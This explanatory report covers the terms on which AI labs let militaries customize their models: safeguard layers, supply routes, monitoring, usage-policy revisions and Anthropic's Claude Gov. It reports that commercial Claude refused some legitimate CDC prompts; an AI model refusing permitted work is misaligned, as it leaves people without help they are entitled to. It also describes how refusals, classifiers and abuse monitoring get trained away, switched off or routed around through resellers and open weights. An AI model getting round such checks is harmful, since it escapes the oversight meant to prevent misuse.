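# Terms on which AI labs let militaries and governments customize their models

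## How a commercial AI model reaches a government network, and what can be changed on the way

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to answer written requests, called prompts. A few American companies, known as AI labs, build the most capable ones. Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes the models behind ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini and xAI makes Grok. The public gets these models with limits. The model declines some requests, filters block others, and customers promise not to use the product for certain purposes. Governments and armed forces buy the same models and often want different limits. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) signed agreements with all four labs, each worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 it broke with Anthropic because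 the company would not permit two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

These deals differ in customization, monitoring and safeguards kept. Customization covers what the government can change, or have the lab change, in the model or its filters. Monitoring covers who can see what users do with the model. Safeguards kept are the limits that the lab could still enforce, not merely cite. All three depend on how each limit works and on whose computers the model runs.

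### The layers of safeguards

A safeguard is anything that stops or limits a use of a model. Safeguards come in layers, which differ in who can change them and whether anyone else would notice a change.

Training is the deepest layer. The lab trains a model on text, then trains it further so that its answers follow human intentions more reliably. This training sets the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Changing them requires more training, which only the lab can do, or a customer to whom the lab has given the weights or a training service. The Pentagon has some influence over this layer. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news site obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The agreements with all four labs provide for "iterative refinement" of their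 models in fields such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, and let the Pentagon share test datasets and mission briefings with the labs. A change in the weights is nearly invisible from outside. Nobody can reliably tell what changed by inspecting the numbers, so a tester has to give the model many prompts and compare its answers with those of an earlier version.

Refusals come from that training. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, refuses to rank targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A user who has only worked with a government version, meaning a model or product altered for government customers, cannot notice that the lab has trained a refusal away.

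System instructions are a much shallower form of customization. Whoever runs the application places this text before the user's prompt to describe the model's role, its users and what it should avoid. An administrator can rewrite the instructions in minutes without changing the model's weights, and ordinary users usually never see them. Their effect is limited, though, and a model firmly trained to refuse certain requests may still refuse them even if the instructions allow them.

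Classifiers are programs, separate from the model, that read prompts or answers and flag or block some of them. Whoever runs the service controls them. OpenAI calls its classifiers and the other controls around a model its safety stack. A classifier's value as a safeguard depends on what happens after it flags something. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how this differs between two versions of Claude. On the commercial version, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, a monitor records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The court ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding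 that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's product from its systems on security grounds.

The remaining limits are written rules or depend on people. A usage policy is the lab's published list of what customers may and may not do. The lab can grant a customer an exception, which may not be public. A contract can repeat, narrow or override the policy, for instance with an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use the model for any purpose the law allows. Both parties have to agree to a change in the contract, and outsiders learn of it only if someone releases the text. Neither document physically prevents the customer from using the model in a prohibited way. The District Court found that the policy covering the Pentagon's use of Claude was a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

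Human review, in which a person reads some of the traffic, depends on who holds the logs. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, and its authorized employees may read prompts and answers that the filters flag. This review stops for any customer whom Microsoft has approved for modified monitoring, and an outsider would have no sign that it had stopped. A lab can also embed engineers, who remain its employees but work inside the customer's organization. OpenAI's amended Pentagon contract of February 27, 2026 provides for this, and The Intercept reported that the engineers can go as far forward as the combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. They may see a good deal, but their task under the contract is to help the military use the system, and secrecy rules presumably restrict what they can tell colleagues at the lab.

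### The routes of supply

How many of these layers the lab still controls after the sale depends on the route the model takes.

A lab keeps the most control when it runs the model as its own cloud service. The customer sends prompts to servers the lab operates, so the lab can in principle log the traffic, update its classifiers quickly and close the account. OpenAI claims much of this control even on classified networks, which are government networks cleared for secret information and cut off from the public internet. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers itself, keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack, has cleared staff "in the loop" and can terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms. The statement doesn't specify whose cloud this is, which employees would receive an alert,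 or how much of the traffic they could read. A classifier that OpenAI wrote can run inside a classified network without any alert reaching OpenAI's offices. The contract's "System Oversight" section might settle the matter, but the government blacked out all of it before releasing the document to The Intercept.

A cloud company's service puts another firm between the lab and the customer. Amazon's cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), copies a lab's model and software into accounts that Amazon staff run. The labs have no access to those accounts, according to AWS's *Data protection*, so they cannot see the logs, prompts or answers. Amazon monitors for misuse, under rules that vary by model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in the edition for its European cloud, Amazon keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review flagged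 items. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only what a classifier has flagged. Some customers can have even this retention waived. Amazon, rather than the lab, can suspend a customer who breaks the rules. Keeping customers' data from the labs is a commercial choice that Amazon can reverse. AWS's *Data retention* lists a setting that permits sharing this data with a model's maker, and some models require that setting.

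Microsoft goes further and makes US agencies responsible for detecting misuse on Azure Government, its cloud for them, where some abuse monitoring features are inactive. In Britain, Microsoft can approve switching off abuse monitoring for sensitive government work, according to *Azure AI Foundry evaluation for UK government adoption*, guidance from Defra, the environment ministry. Microsoft announced in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) that US agencies could use its OpenAI service at every classification level. Cloud companies can also contract directly with the Pentagon. Microsoft and AWS were among the companies that signed agreements with it for classified work in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026).

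An integrator is a contractor that builds the model into its own larger system. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (New York Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models spread through the Pentagon this way because the lab agreed to combine them with software from Palantir, a data-analytics company with approval for classified operations. An integrator adds another party to the agreements between the lab and the government. The District Court noted that it was the Pentagon's platform partners that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. A lab that suspected a breach would probably have to work through the integrator, using whatever information the integrator or the Pentagon chose to give it.

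On some classified networks, the lab delivers a copy of the model and can then no longer see or control it. Whether Anthropic kept such control was central to the Pentagon's security case against the company. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behavior during military operations. The District Court found that it could do neither. A deployed Claude model is static, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Nor can it send a software update; it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before approving it for use. Anthropic supplied this evidence and had an obvious interest in showing that it kept no hidden control, but the government, which had just as strong an interest in proving the opposite, offered no rebuttal and backed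 away from the claim. The lab's remaining leverage is over the next version, which it can train differently or decline to supply.

Customers get the most control over a model when the lab gives them its weights. They can then run the model on any suitable machine, retrain it and remove every filter, and the lab can neither see this nor stop it. OpenAI lets anyone download the weights of its gpt-oss models, and AWS exempts those models from the data retention it applies to OpenAI's other products. Having a copy on a classified network does not necessarily give an agency the same control, because an operator can restrict access to the weights so that the agency can send prompts but not retrain the model. The arrangement is not always public. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on its Venado supercomputer after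 the machine had moved to a classified network. It did not say who controls the weights there or whether OpenAI can withdraw them.

### Four kinds of customization

"Customized for government" can mean anything from adding a database connection to changing what the model refuses to do, and the difference matters greatly for safety.

Giving a model access to data or tools does not change the model itself. In September 2026, Microsoft announced on its *Azure Government* blog a service that lets agencies build systems that reason over authorized information and use approved tools. An agency that connects such a system to its maintenance records has customized it heavily without loosening any safeguards. It may still have made errors more serious, because a model that can act through tools does more damage when it goes wrong than one that only writes text.

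Changing the instructions alters how the model behaves in one application. An agency might write that all users are cleared intelligence analysts and that summaries of weapons reports need no warnings. The model's training still limits how far the instructions can change its behavior, and deleting them restores the old behavior.

Loosening classifiers lets more content past the filters. Any Microsoft customer can adjust how severe content must be before the filters on the company's AI models act. Turning the filters partly or fully off requires Microsoft's approval, which is available only to customers that a Microsoft account team manages or that belong to an eligible program. The model can still refuse requests itself, and the customer is still bound by its promise to follow the rules, but if monitoring is also off, nobody at Microsoft would be checking whether the customer follows them.

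Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can change how often the model itself refuses requests. A Pentagon document obtained by The Intercept lists the refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables and defines them as models for national-security uses with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording. The document gives no method, but fine-tuning of this kind would aim to produce a model that seldom refuses. Because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, its effects remain when the weights are moved to another system, unlike a filter setting.

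Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". That reading is possible, but three words are thin evidence for it, and the document doesn't list the requests the Pentagon had in mind. Wanting fewer refusals can also be reasonable. According to the District Court, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. New instructions, a looser classifier or a different version of the model could each fix such refusals, and the user would see the same result.

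### Prototype agreements and the evidence on their terms

Each of the four deals of July 2025 is an "other transaction" agreement with a two-year term, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD's Biggest AI Deal Yet*. A prototype agreement of this kind is a Pentagon contract for trial technology, and it is generally exempt from federal procurement laws and regulations, as the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* (2019) explained. The Pentagon has had the authority since 1989, according to MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), and a law for fiscal year 2015 allowed prototypes to move into production without further competition. In March 2025 the secretary of defense made these agreements the default for one class of software purchases, and in April the president ordered the Pentagon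 to prefer them, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reported. Their flexibility attracts companies that have never sold to the military, but it also weakens control. In GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), Pentagon officials cited the risk of less oversight of contractors' spending. The Pentagon committed over $16 billion through prototype agreements in fiscal year 2024, and GAO found that the Pentagon does not know to what extent they led to production. Because of the exemption, the terms for an AI model depend mostly on the negotiated text. If the negotiators never settled who monitors the model or who may retrain it, few standard procurement clauses will fill the gap.

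That text is hard to get. Toh and Ayoub (2026) observed in *The Business of Military AI* that even the military's inventories of its AI systems are secret. Outsiders rely on four grades of evidence. Contract text that the government has released is the most direct, but redactions can remove the clause that matters. Court records contain sworn statements and findings that an opponent had the chance to contest. Company statements commit the company in public, though the company chooses which clauses to quote. Press reports of documents, or of what unnamed officials said, are often the only source on a classified deal, and readers cannot check them.

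The ranking is only a rough guide, as the "minimal refusal rates" document shows. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for only final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would be sent later. OpenAI called it an early Pentagon proposal, and the Pentagon said that the phrase "minimal refusal rates" does not appear in any active contract with the company. Neither gave The Intercept the full contract. The February 27 amendment, which covers classified networks, has the same heading on testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", but the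 government redacted all the text under it.

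## How the labs rewrote their public rules on military use, 2023 to 2025

Because so much contract text is secret or redacted, a lab's usage policy is often the only statement of its terms that the public can read in full. In 2023, OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibited military use of their models, and Google had pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. By February 2025, OpenAI had deleted its ban, Meta had exempted the United States and some allies from its ban, and Google had withdrawn its pledge.

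### OpenAI's deleted ban

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and its examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version banned using the service "to harm yourself or others" and kept developing or using weapons as an example, but dropped "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported it within days, and The Decoder, a technology news site, published screenshots of both versions. The changelog under OpenAI's policy still describes that revision only as making the text "clearer" and adding guidance for specific services.

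The revision allowed for military work that involves no weapons and injures nobody, such as paperwork or the defense of computer networks. OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, first said it was meant to set out universal principles that are easy to remember. He later added by email that the company wanted to pursue some national-security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told the World Economic Forum that the company was also discussing tools to reduce suicides among veterans and would keep its ban on developing weapons, Semafor reported. Felix said the military still could not use the models to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems.

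Much military work is neither paperwork nor weapons use, and Felix declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all of it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the new wording left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as nobody used its models to develop weapons, narrowly defined. She thought it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command system around it. Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that the new text put flexibility and legal compliance ahead of safety, since much of warfare is lawful. Enforcement was already in doubt under the old wording, because in 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would apply the old ban to the Pentagon.

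Sarah Shoker argues in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that the leading labs have no coherent policy on military use, and that vague, frequently changing rules help the companies by preserving "optionality" for their leaders. She led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, often gave feedback on its military rules, and left in June 2025. She draws only on public reporting, so her account of the labs' motives is informed opinion rather than inside evidence. Her main example is a Pentagon trial of drone swarms that used OpenAI's open models. In February 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson said that such use would have to comply with the usage policy. Shoker points out that compliance depends on whether a tool that turns spoken orders into digital commands counts as part of the weapon.

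OpenAI's next major revision, *Usage policies* (2025), took effect on October 29 of that year and had stricter wording. It banned the "development, procurement, or use" of weapons and explicitly mentioned conventional weapons. It also banned any use for national security or intelligence "without our review and approval", so an intelligence agency would have needed OpenAI's permission even to summarize documents. The text included no criteria for approval and didn't specify whether approval could lift the ban on weapons.

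The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on November 20, 2026. It keeps the wording on weapons and extends the approval requirement to law enforcement. It also states that OpenAI may grant "case-by-case exceptions" to some of its bans after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. An exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions, and OpenAI may put it in a written agreement. The policy does not commit OpenAI to publishing exceptions or reporting how many exist.

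Even for approved customers, OpenAI's principles for national-security partnerships, which the policy now incorporates, rule out mass domestic surveillance, the evasion of legal oversight, and decisions on the use of force without "appropriate human judgment". The surveillance limit protects people within a government's own jurisdiction, so it doesn't cover foreigners abroad. At home, it bans collecting and analyzing data only when this is "unauthorized or unconstrained". People can exercise human judgment by deciding in advance what type of target a system may engage, where and for how long, without approving every action. Targeting gets closer scrutiny but is "not categorically disallowed", and OpenAI does not exclude offensive operations as such.

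In January 2024, OpenAI's spokesperson said that no military could use the company's models to injure people. OpenAI can now approve such uses. It expects its decisions to build up a body of precedent, but its commitment to share that precedent covers only people inside the company, and only as far as secrecy rules allow. Outsiders will be able to read the principles but not see how OpenAI applies them.

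### Meta's exception for governments

Meta kept its ban on military use but made an exception for the US and some of its allies. Its Llama models have open weights, so anyone who accepts the license can download them. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, from 2023, prohibited uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and work on items under US arms-export controls. In November 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that US defense and national-security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. A Meta representative told Mobile World Live, a trade publication, that the company had extended the offer to agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

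Clegg's main argument was competition with China. He expected one open model family to become a global standard, as the Linux operating system had, and thought democracies would be better off if it were American. He also cited uses such as logistics, tracking terrorist financing and cyber defense. In one of the projects he announced, Scale AI, a contractor that prepares data and models, was fine-tuning Llama for missions such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Scale AI was therefore changing the weights of a model that Meta had trained.

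Meta's announcement of the exception did not rule out any particular military use, even weapons. Clegg referred to "responsible and ethical" uses, international law and a political declaration on military AI endorsed by the United States and many allies, and he made the governments responsible for lawful use. The ban still applied to everyone else. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) described Meta as approving projects that its policy still forbade. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, published in 2025, repeats the words "military, warfare" and adds references to US laws on biological and chemical weapons. It does not mention the exception, so from the policy alone the Pentagon would appear to be violating it.

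Meta can also grant exceptions without announcing them. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that government agencies and their partners can email a detailed request if the policy prohibits what they want to do, and that Meta considers each request individually. It also says Meta cannot see what users type into a downloaded model or what the model outputs. Meta could therefore approve a request to use a model for planning supply convoys and not find out that the agency was using it to choose targets.

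The ban had little practical force to begin with. Chinese researchers with reported ties to the People's Liberation Army built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, by fine-tuning Llama 2, according to a Reuters investigation summarized in heise online's *Metas Llama is used for military purposes*. Heise online doubted that ChatBIT was especially powerful. Meta's license prohibited the project, but nothing in the model or its distribution prevented it. With open weights, a usage policy mainly restrains organizations that care about breaching a license, and Meta's exception lifted the ban for some of the largest of these.

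As of late 2026, Meta's developer site still offers Llama under these rules and also lists a newer model family, Muse. Each Llama policy names the Llama version it governs, so none covers military use of Muse.

### Google's withdrawn pledges and xAI's short list

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to detect objects in drone footage. Google called its software "non-offensive", a description that Shoker regards as a public-relations device, because software that finds targets is part of the system that strikes them. In response to the protest, Google published AI principles later that year that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

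In February 2025 Google removed its entire list of uses of AI that it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, justified the new principles by citing the global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it does not rule out any category of product, so it decides case by case whether to take on weapons and surveillance work. Human Rights Watch criticized Google for abandoning limits it had set for itself.

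Google's old list was weaker than a usage policy. It described what Google itself would design or deploy and placed no obligations on customers. Google alone interpreted the list, and no customer or outsider could enforce it, so it needed no clause on private exceptions.

xAI had no comparable pledge to withdraw. The acceptable use policy it published in January 2025 prohibited serious harm to human life and the development of biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction. It did not address armed forces or conventional weapons. A defense ministry could not have learned from it whether planning an airstrike was allowed.

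### OpenAI's models on Microsoft's terms

All these rules depend on the customer having agreed to them, and a customer who buys through another company may not have. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, began offering OpenAI's models through its government cloud in June 2023, seven months before OpenAI deleted its military ban. The Defense Department already used that cloud. An official of the Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon unit that collects and shares military research, confirmed that the center would experiment with the models, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023).

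In October 2023, Microsoft gave a presentation at a Pentagon training seminar. Among the "common" federal uses it listed was creating images with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to train battle management systems, the software commanders use to follow a fight and direct fire. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) drew on the slides, which had been available on a public website. Microsoft said that the Pentagon had not begun using DALL-E in this way. OpenAI said that it had no part in the pitch, had sold the Pentagon nothing, and prohibited the use of its tools to develop weapons or injure people. Microsoft said that its own policies applied if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool under a Microsoft contract.

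In March 2026, WIRED cited unnamed sources who said the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft in 2023, a report summarized in Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that its service was available to the US government that year under Microsoft's terms, but didn't say when the Pentagon got access. The Defense Technical Information Center's 2023 statement makes the report's central claim quite credible, at least for small trials.

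"Workaround" is a less certain description, because it suggests that the Pentagon evaded a rule that applied to it, and OpenAI's ban probably didn't apply. A usage policy binds a customer through the agreement the customer accepts, and here that agreement was with Microsoft. OpenAI could have required Microsoft to pass its rules on to buyers, just as the Pentagon's platform partners accepted Anthropic's usage policy, but Microsoft has publicly referred only to its own terms. Even if the ban had applied to the Pentagon, whether it covered a research archive's trials is debatable, because OpenAI had listed "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm.

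Microsoft's terms were looser on this point. A 2024 version of its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* does not ban military use or weapons, though it requires human oversight of decisions that could injure someone and forbids ongoing surveillance of people without their consent. Customers also had to keep to the uses they had declared when they applied for access, so Microsoft rather than OpenAI knew and accepted the stated purpose. The successor code of April 2025 has no military clause either. Its ban on using the services "in any manner that can inflict harm" would exclude most of warfare if Microsoft applied it literally, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the company's open promotion of its AI to the military. The code's restriction on identifying people by their faces or voices exempts customers whom Microsoft has approved for modified filtering or monitoring.

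OpenAI was also badly placed to notice a breach. Microsoft does not give OpenAI access to customers' prompts or the models' answers, and the models run without contacting OpenAI's services. In its 2023 launch post for government customers, Microsoft recommended that agencies apply to modify the content filters and data logging, to keep government data from accumulating in the commercial cloud, where the models then ran. If an agency was approved, neither company would have had a record to inspect afterward. Microsoft's current terms still allow automated checks of such customers' traffic as it passes through, and Microsoft can restrict an account after signs of severe or repeated abuse.

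The arrangement continued after the ban ended. In September 2024 US Africa Command, which runs American military operations on most of the continent, justified a purchase of Microsoft cloud services worth less than $15 million partly by its need for "OpenAI tools". The Intercept obtained the procurement document and reported on it in *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024). The document lists delayed decisions and poorer awareness of threats as the risks of going without the services. OpenAI told The Intercept that it had no partnership with the command and referred questions to Microsoft, which did not immediately respond. The document describes the intended uses too generally to show whether they would have breached OpenAI's remaining ban on harm.

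OpenAI's policy of November 2026 partly addresses the gap. A company must now get OpenAI's approval before running a platform that gives others direct access to OpenAI's models, so OpenAI can set conditions for new resellers. The clause does not itself extend OpenAI's usage policy to a reseller's customers, and it doesn't mention existing resellers with their own agreements, such as Microsoft.

### How well public policies predict contracts

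Even where a lab sells directly to the government, its published policy has been a poor guide to the contract. When OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply models for classified networks, its public policy banned the use of its services for weapons. The contract clause that OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to the law, operational requirements and established safety procedures. Military use of weapons can be lawful, so whether the Pentagon could use the model to help carry out a strike depended on whether the contract took precedence over the public ban. Shoker raised the same problem about the drone trial, asking whether OpenAI had changed the policy that supposedly governed it by accepting the "lawful purposes" wording.

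The limits built into a model can also be stricter or looser than the written ones. In *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, Albergotti (2026) reported on an earlier deal covering GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. OpenAI accepted "all lawful uses", giving up its own restrictions on what the military did. But it supplied the same ChatGPT that the public uses, so the model could still refuse some requests that the contract allowed. Albergotti wrote that Google and xAI had accepted the clause earlier and had removed some restrictions from their models. His account relies on people briefed on the talks, and none of the companies had commented when it was published.

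A usage policy would not reveal a change to the lab's own product, because it regulates only customers. OpenAI forbids users to circumvent its safeguards, for example, but its policy does not stop OpenAI from training a version that refuses less. The disputed Pentagon document, which included a request for "minimal refusal rates," could have become a signed contract without contradicting the public rules. In defending its classified deal, OpenAI itself argued that usage policies are weak protection, and criticized other labs for loosening their safeguards and relying mainly on such policies in national-security work.

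OpenAI has changed its public rules both before and after taking on military work. It changed them in January 2024 and then openly pursued Pentagon work. In 2026, it signed the classified contract in February but didn't add the national-security principles to its usage policy until November. Anthropic's rules moved in the same direction in 2024, when the company began offering Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies, as *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* noted. Unusually, the public can read part of Anthropic's written exceptions for selected government customers.

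Public rules have some value as evidence. Journalists found OpenAI's deletion within days, whereas a similar change to a classified contract could stay hidden for years. Outsiders can also learn from an approval clause that an agency's use depends on a private decision by the company, though not what the company decided. Alan Rozenshtein, a former attorney in the Justice Department's national security division, said of OpenAI's public assurances in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* that if the company had really barred the National Security Agency from using its tools, the restriction would be in the contract, and only releasing the contract could settle the matter.

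## Claude Gov and Anthropic's exceptions for government customers

The wording of Anthropic's 2025 contract with the Pentagon was still secret when the two fell out in early 2026. But the company had already published its rules for granting governments exceptions, and sworn descriptions of the government version of Claude later became public through Anthropic's lawsuits.

### The 2024 exceptions

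In 2024 Anthropic began offering Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet through Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies and its cloud for government customers. It also wrote exceptions to its usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies", according to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*. The exceptions allowed legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's examples were fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomacy to prevent it.

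The rest of the policy still applied. Anthropic's support page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* keeps the bans on disinformation, censorship, domestic surveillance, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons. Under these terms, an analyst could ask Claude to summarize foreign reports of troop movements, but not to help aim missiles at the troops.

Anthropic decides which agencies qualify by weighing whether its models suit the proposed use, what the agency may legally do, what safeguards exist against misuse and mistakes, how much independent and democratic oversight the agency faces, and how willing the agency is to keep up a dialogue with Anthropic. The page sets no minimum for any factor and does not commit Anthropic to naming the agencies it accepts. The last factor later mattered a great deal, because Anthropic had few other ways to find out what the Pentagon was doing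 with Claude.

The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2 on Anthropic's own scale, which requires stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. Anthropic said the limit applied "at present". Its later announcement of Claude Gov did not give that model's level, so readers could not tell whether the limit still held.

By January 2026 the military's permissions went well beyond the published example. The policy that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted allowed offensive cyber operations and "certain intelligence collection" as well as analysis, according to the August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Collection goes further than analysis because it gathers new information rather than interpreting what an agency already holds. The support page mentions neither collection nor offensive cyber operations. It doesn't strictly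 contradict the policy, since it offers intelligence analysis only as an example, and Anthropic could argue that an authorized attack on a foreign network isn't "malicious". But anyone relying on the page would have thought the military's permissions were much narrower than they were. The evidence for the wider permissions is good because it comes from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector.

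It's less clear what happened to the ban on designing or using weapons. When the court described the Pentagon's version of the policy, it mentioned two prohibitions that had applied throughout, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its earlier ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (March 2026), quoted more careful wording, that since March 2025 the policy had "imposed broad restrictions that would have prohibited" both uses. The two limits that Anthropic later refused to give up may therefore have started as consequences of wider bans, not as separate clauses. The commentator thezvi (2026) wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the contract stated both explicitly, but he had not seen its text and relied partly on private sources.

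### From Palantir's platform to Claude Gov

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that Amazon's cloud arm was the third partner. Palantir's platform was cleared for information up to "secret". Scientific American described Claude as the first large language model, by public accounts, to operate inside classified systems. In July 2025 Anthropic said Palantir had integrated Claude into "mission workflows" on classified networks, where it helped defense and intelligence organizations process large amounts of complex data.

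The Pentagon started using Claude Gov in March 2025, again through partners' platforms. The model could analyze documents marked "Top Secret", a level above the original Palantir platform's clearance. The public learned of it only in June, when Anthropic announced that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using it. A person familiar with the product confirmed the top-secret use to Nextgov/FCW (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

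The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency also vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects. The clearance did not let Anthropic see into its customers' systems. The district court found that the Pentagon had not identified any supply-chain risk in Anthropic before March 2026, although the usage restrictions had been in place the whole time.

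By February 2026, the uses had grown far beyond the 2024 examples. In a public statement on the dispute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic described Claude as "extensively deployed" across the Pentagon and other national-security agencies.

### How the government version differs

Anthropic's June 2025 announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, briefly describes four improvements. Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", understand intelligence and defense documents better, are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better. Anthropic built the models using feedback from its government customers.

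The first item changes a safeguard. Caution over documents with secrecy markings presumably makes sense for an ordinary model, since most people who paste one into a chatbot should not have it. The same caution makes the product useless to a cleared analyst on a classified network. Reducing these refusals need not make the model more likely to help with anything harmful. But the announcement does not specify whether refusals on other subjects also became rarer, and classified material includes plans for strikes and surveillance as well as routine reports.

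Anthropic also wrote that Claude Gov had undergone "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models, but it published no results with that statement. The announcement doesn't give refusal rates for Claude Gov and the commercial version, list the subjects on which they differ, or describe how Claude Gov responds to requests that the usage policy forbids. It also doesn't identify the commercial model from which Anthropic developed Claude Gov or explain how the company reduced the refusals. The district court called the Claude Gov models "dedicated models", which suggests that they have different weights rather than just new instructions for an ordinary Claude. If so, the same tests could give quite different results on the two versions, and knowing that Anthropic ran them reveals little about how safe Claude Gov is.

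According to the court record, the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training, real-time safeguards and the usage policy. The district court found that "some" of them also exist on Claude Gov.

Training is the layer with the least public detail. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a September ruling that upheld a separate exclusion of Claude from Pentagon systems, describes how Anthropic trains Claude in general. Anthropic has disabled specific tasks, such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles on matters such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. How much of this Anthropic kept in Claude Gov is not public. Thezvi wrote that the government model still refused some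 requests and was not a "helpful only" model, meaning one trained to comply with whatever the user asks. That fits the announcement, which said the model refuses "less".

The passive monitor is the only part of the real-time layer that remains on Claude Gov. Anthropic cannot read its risk scores, so the monitor is of no use to the company. The court did not say who can read the scores or whether anyone must act on a high one. If the Pentagon or a contractor reviews them, the monitor could help the military catch its own users' mistakes.

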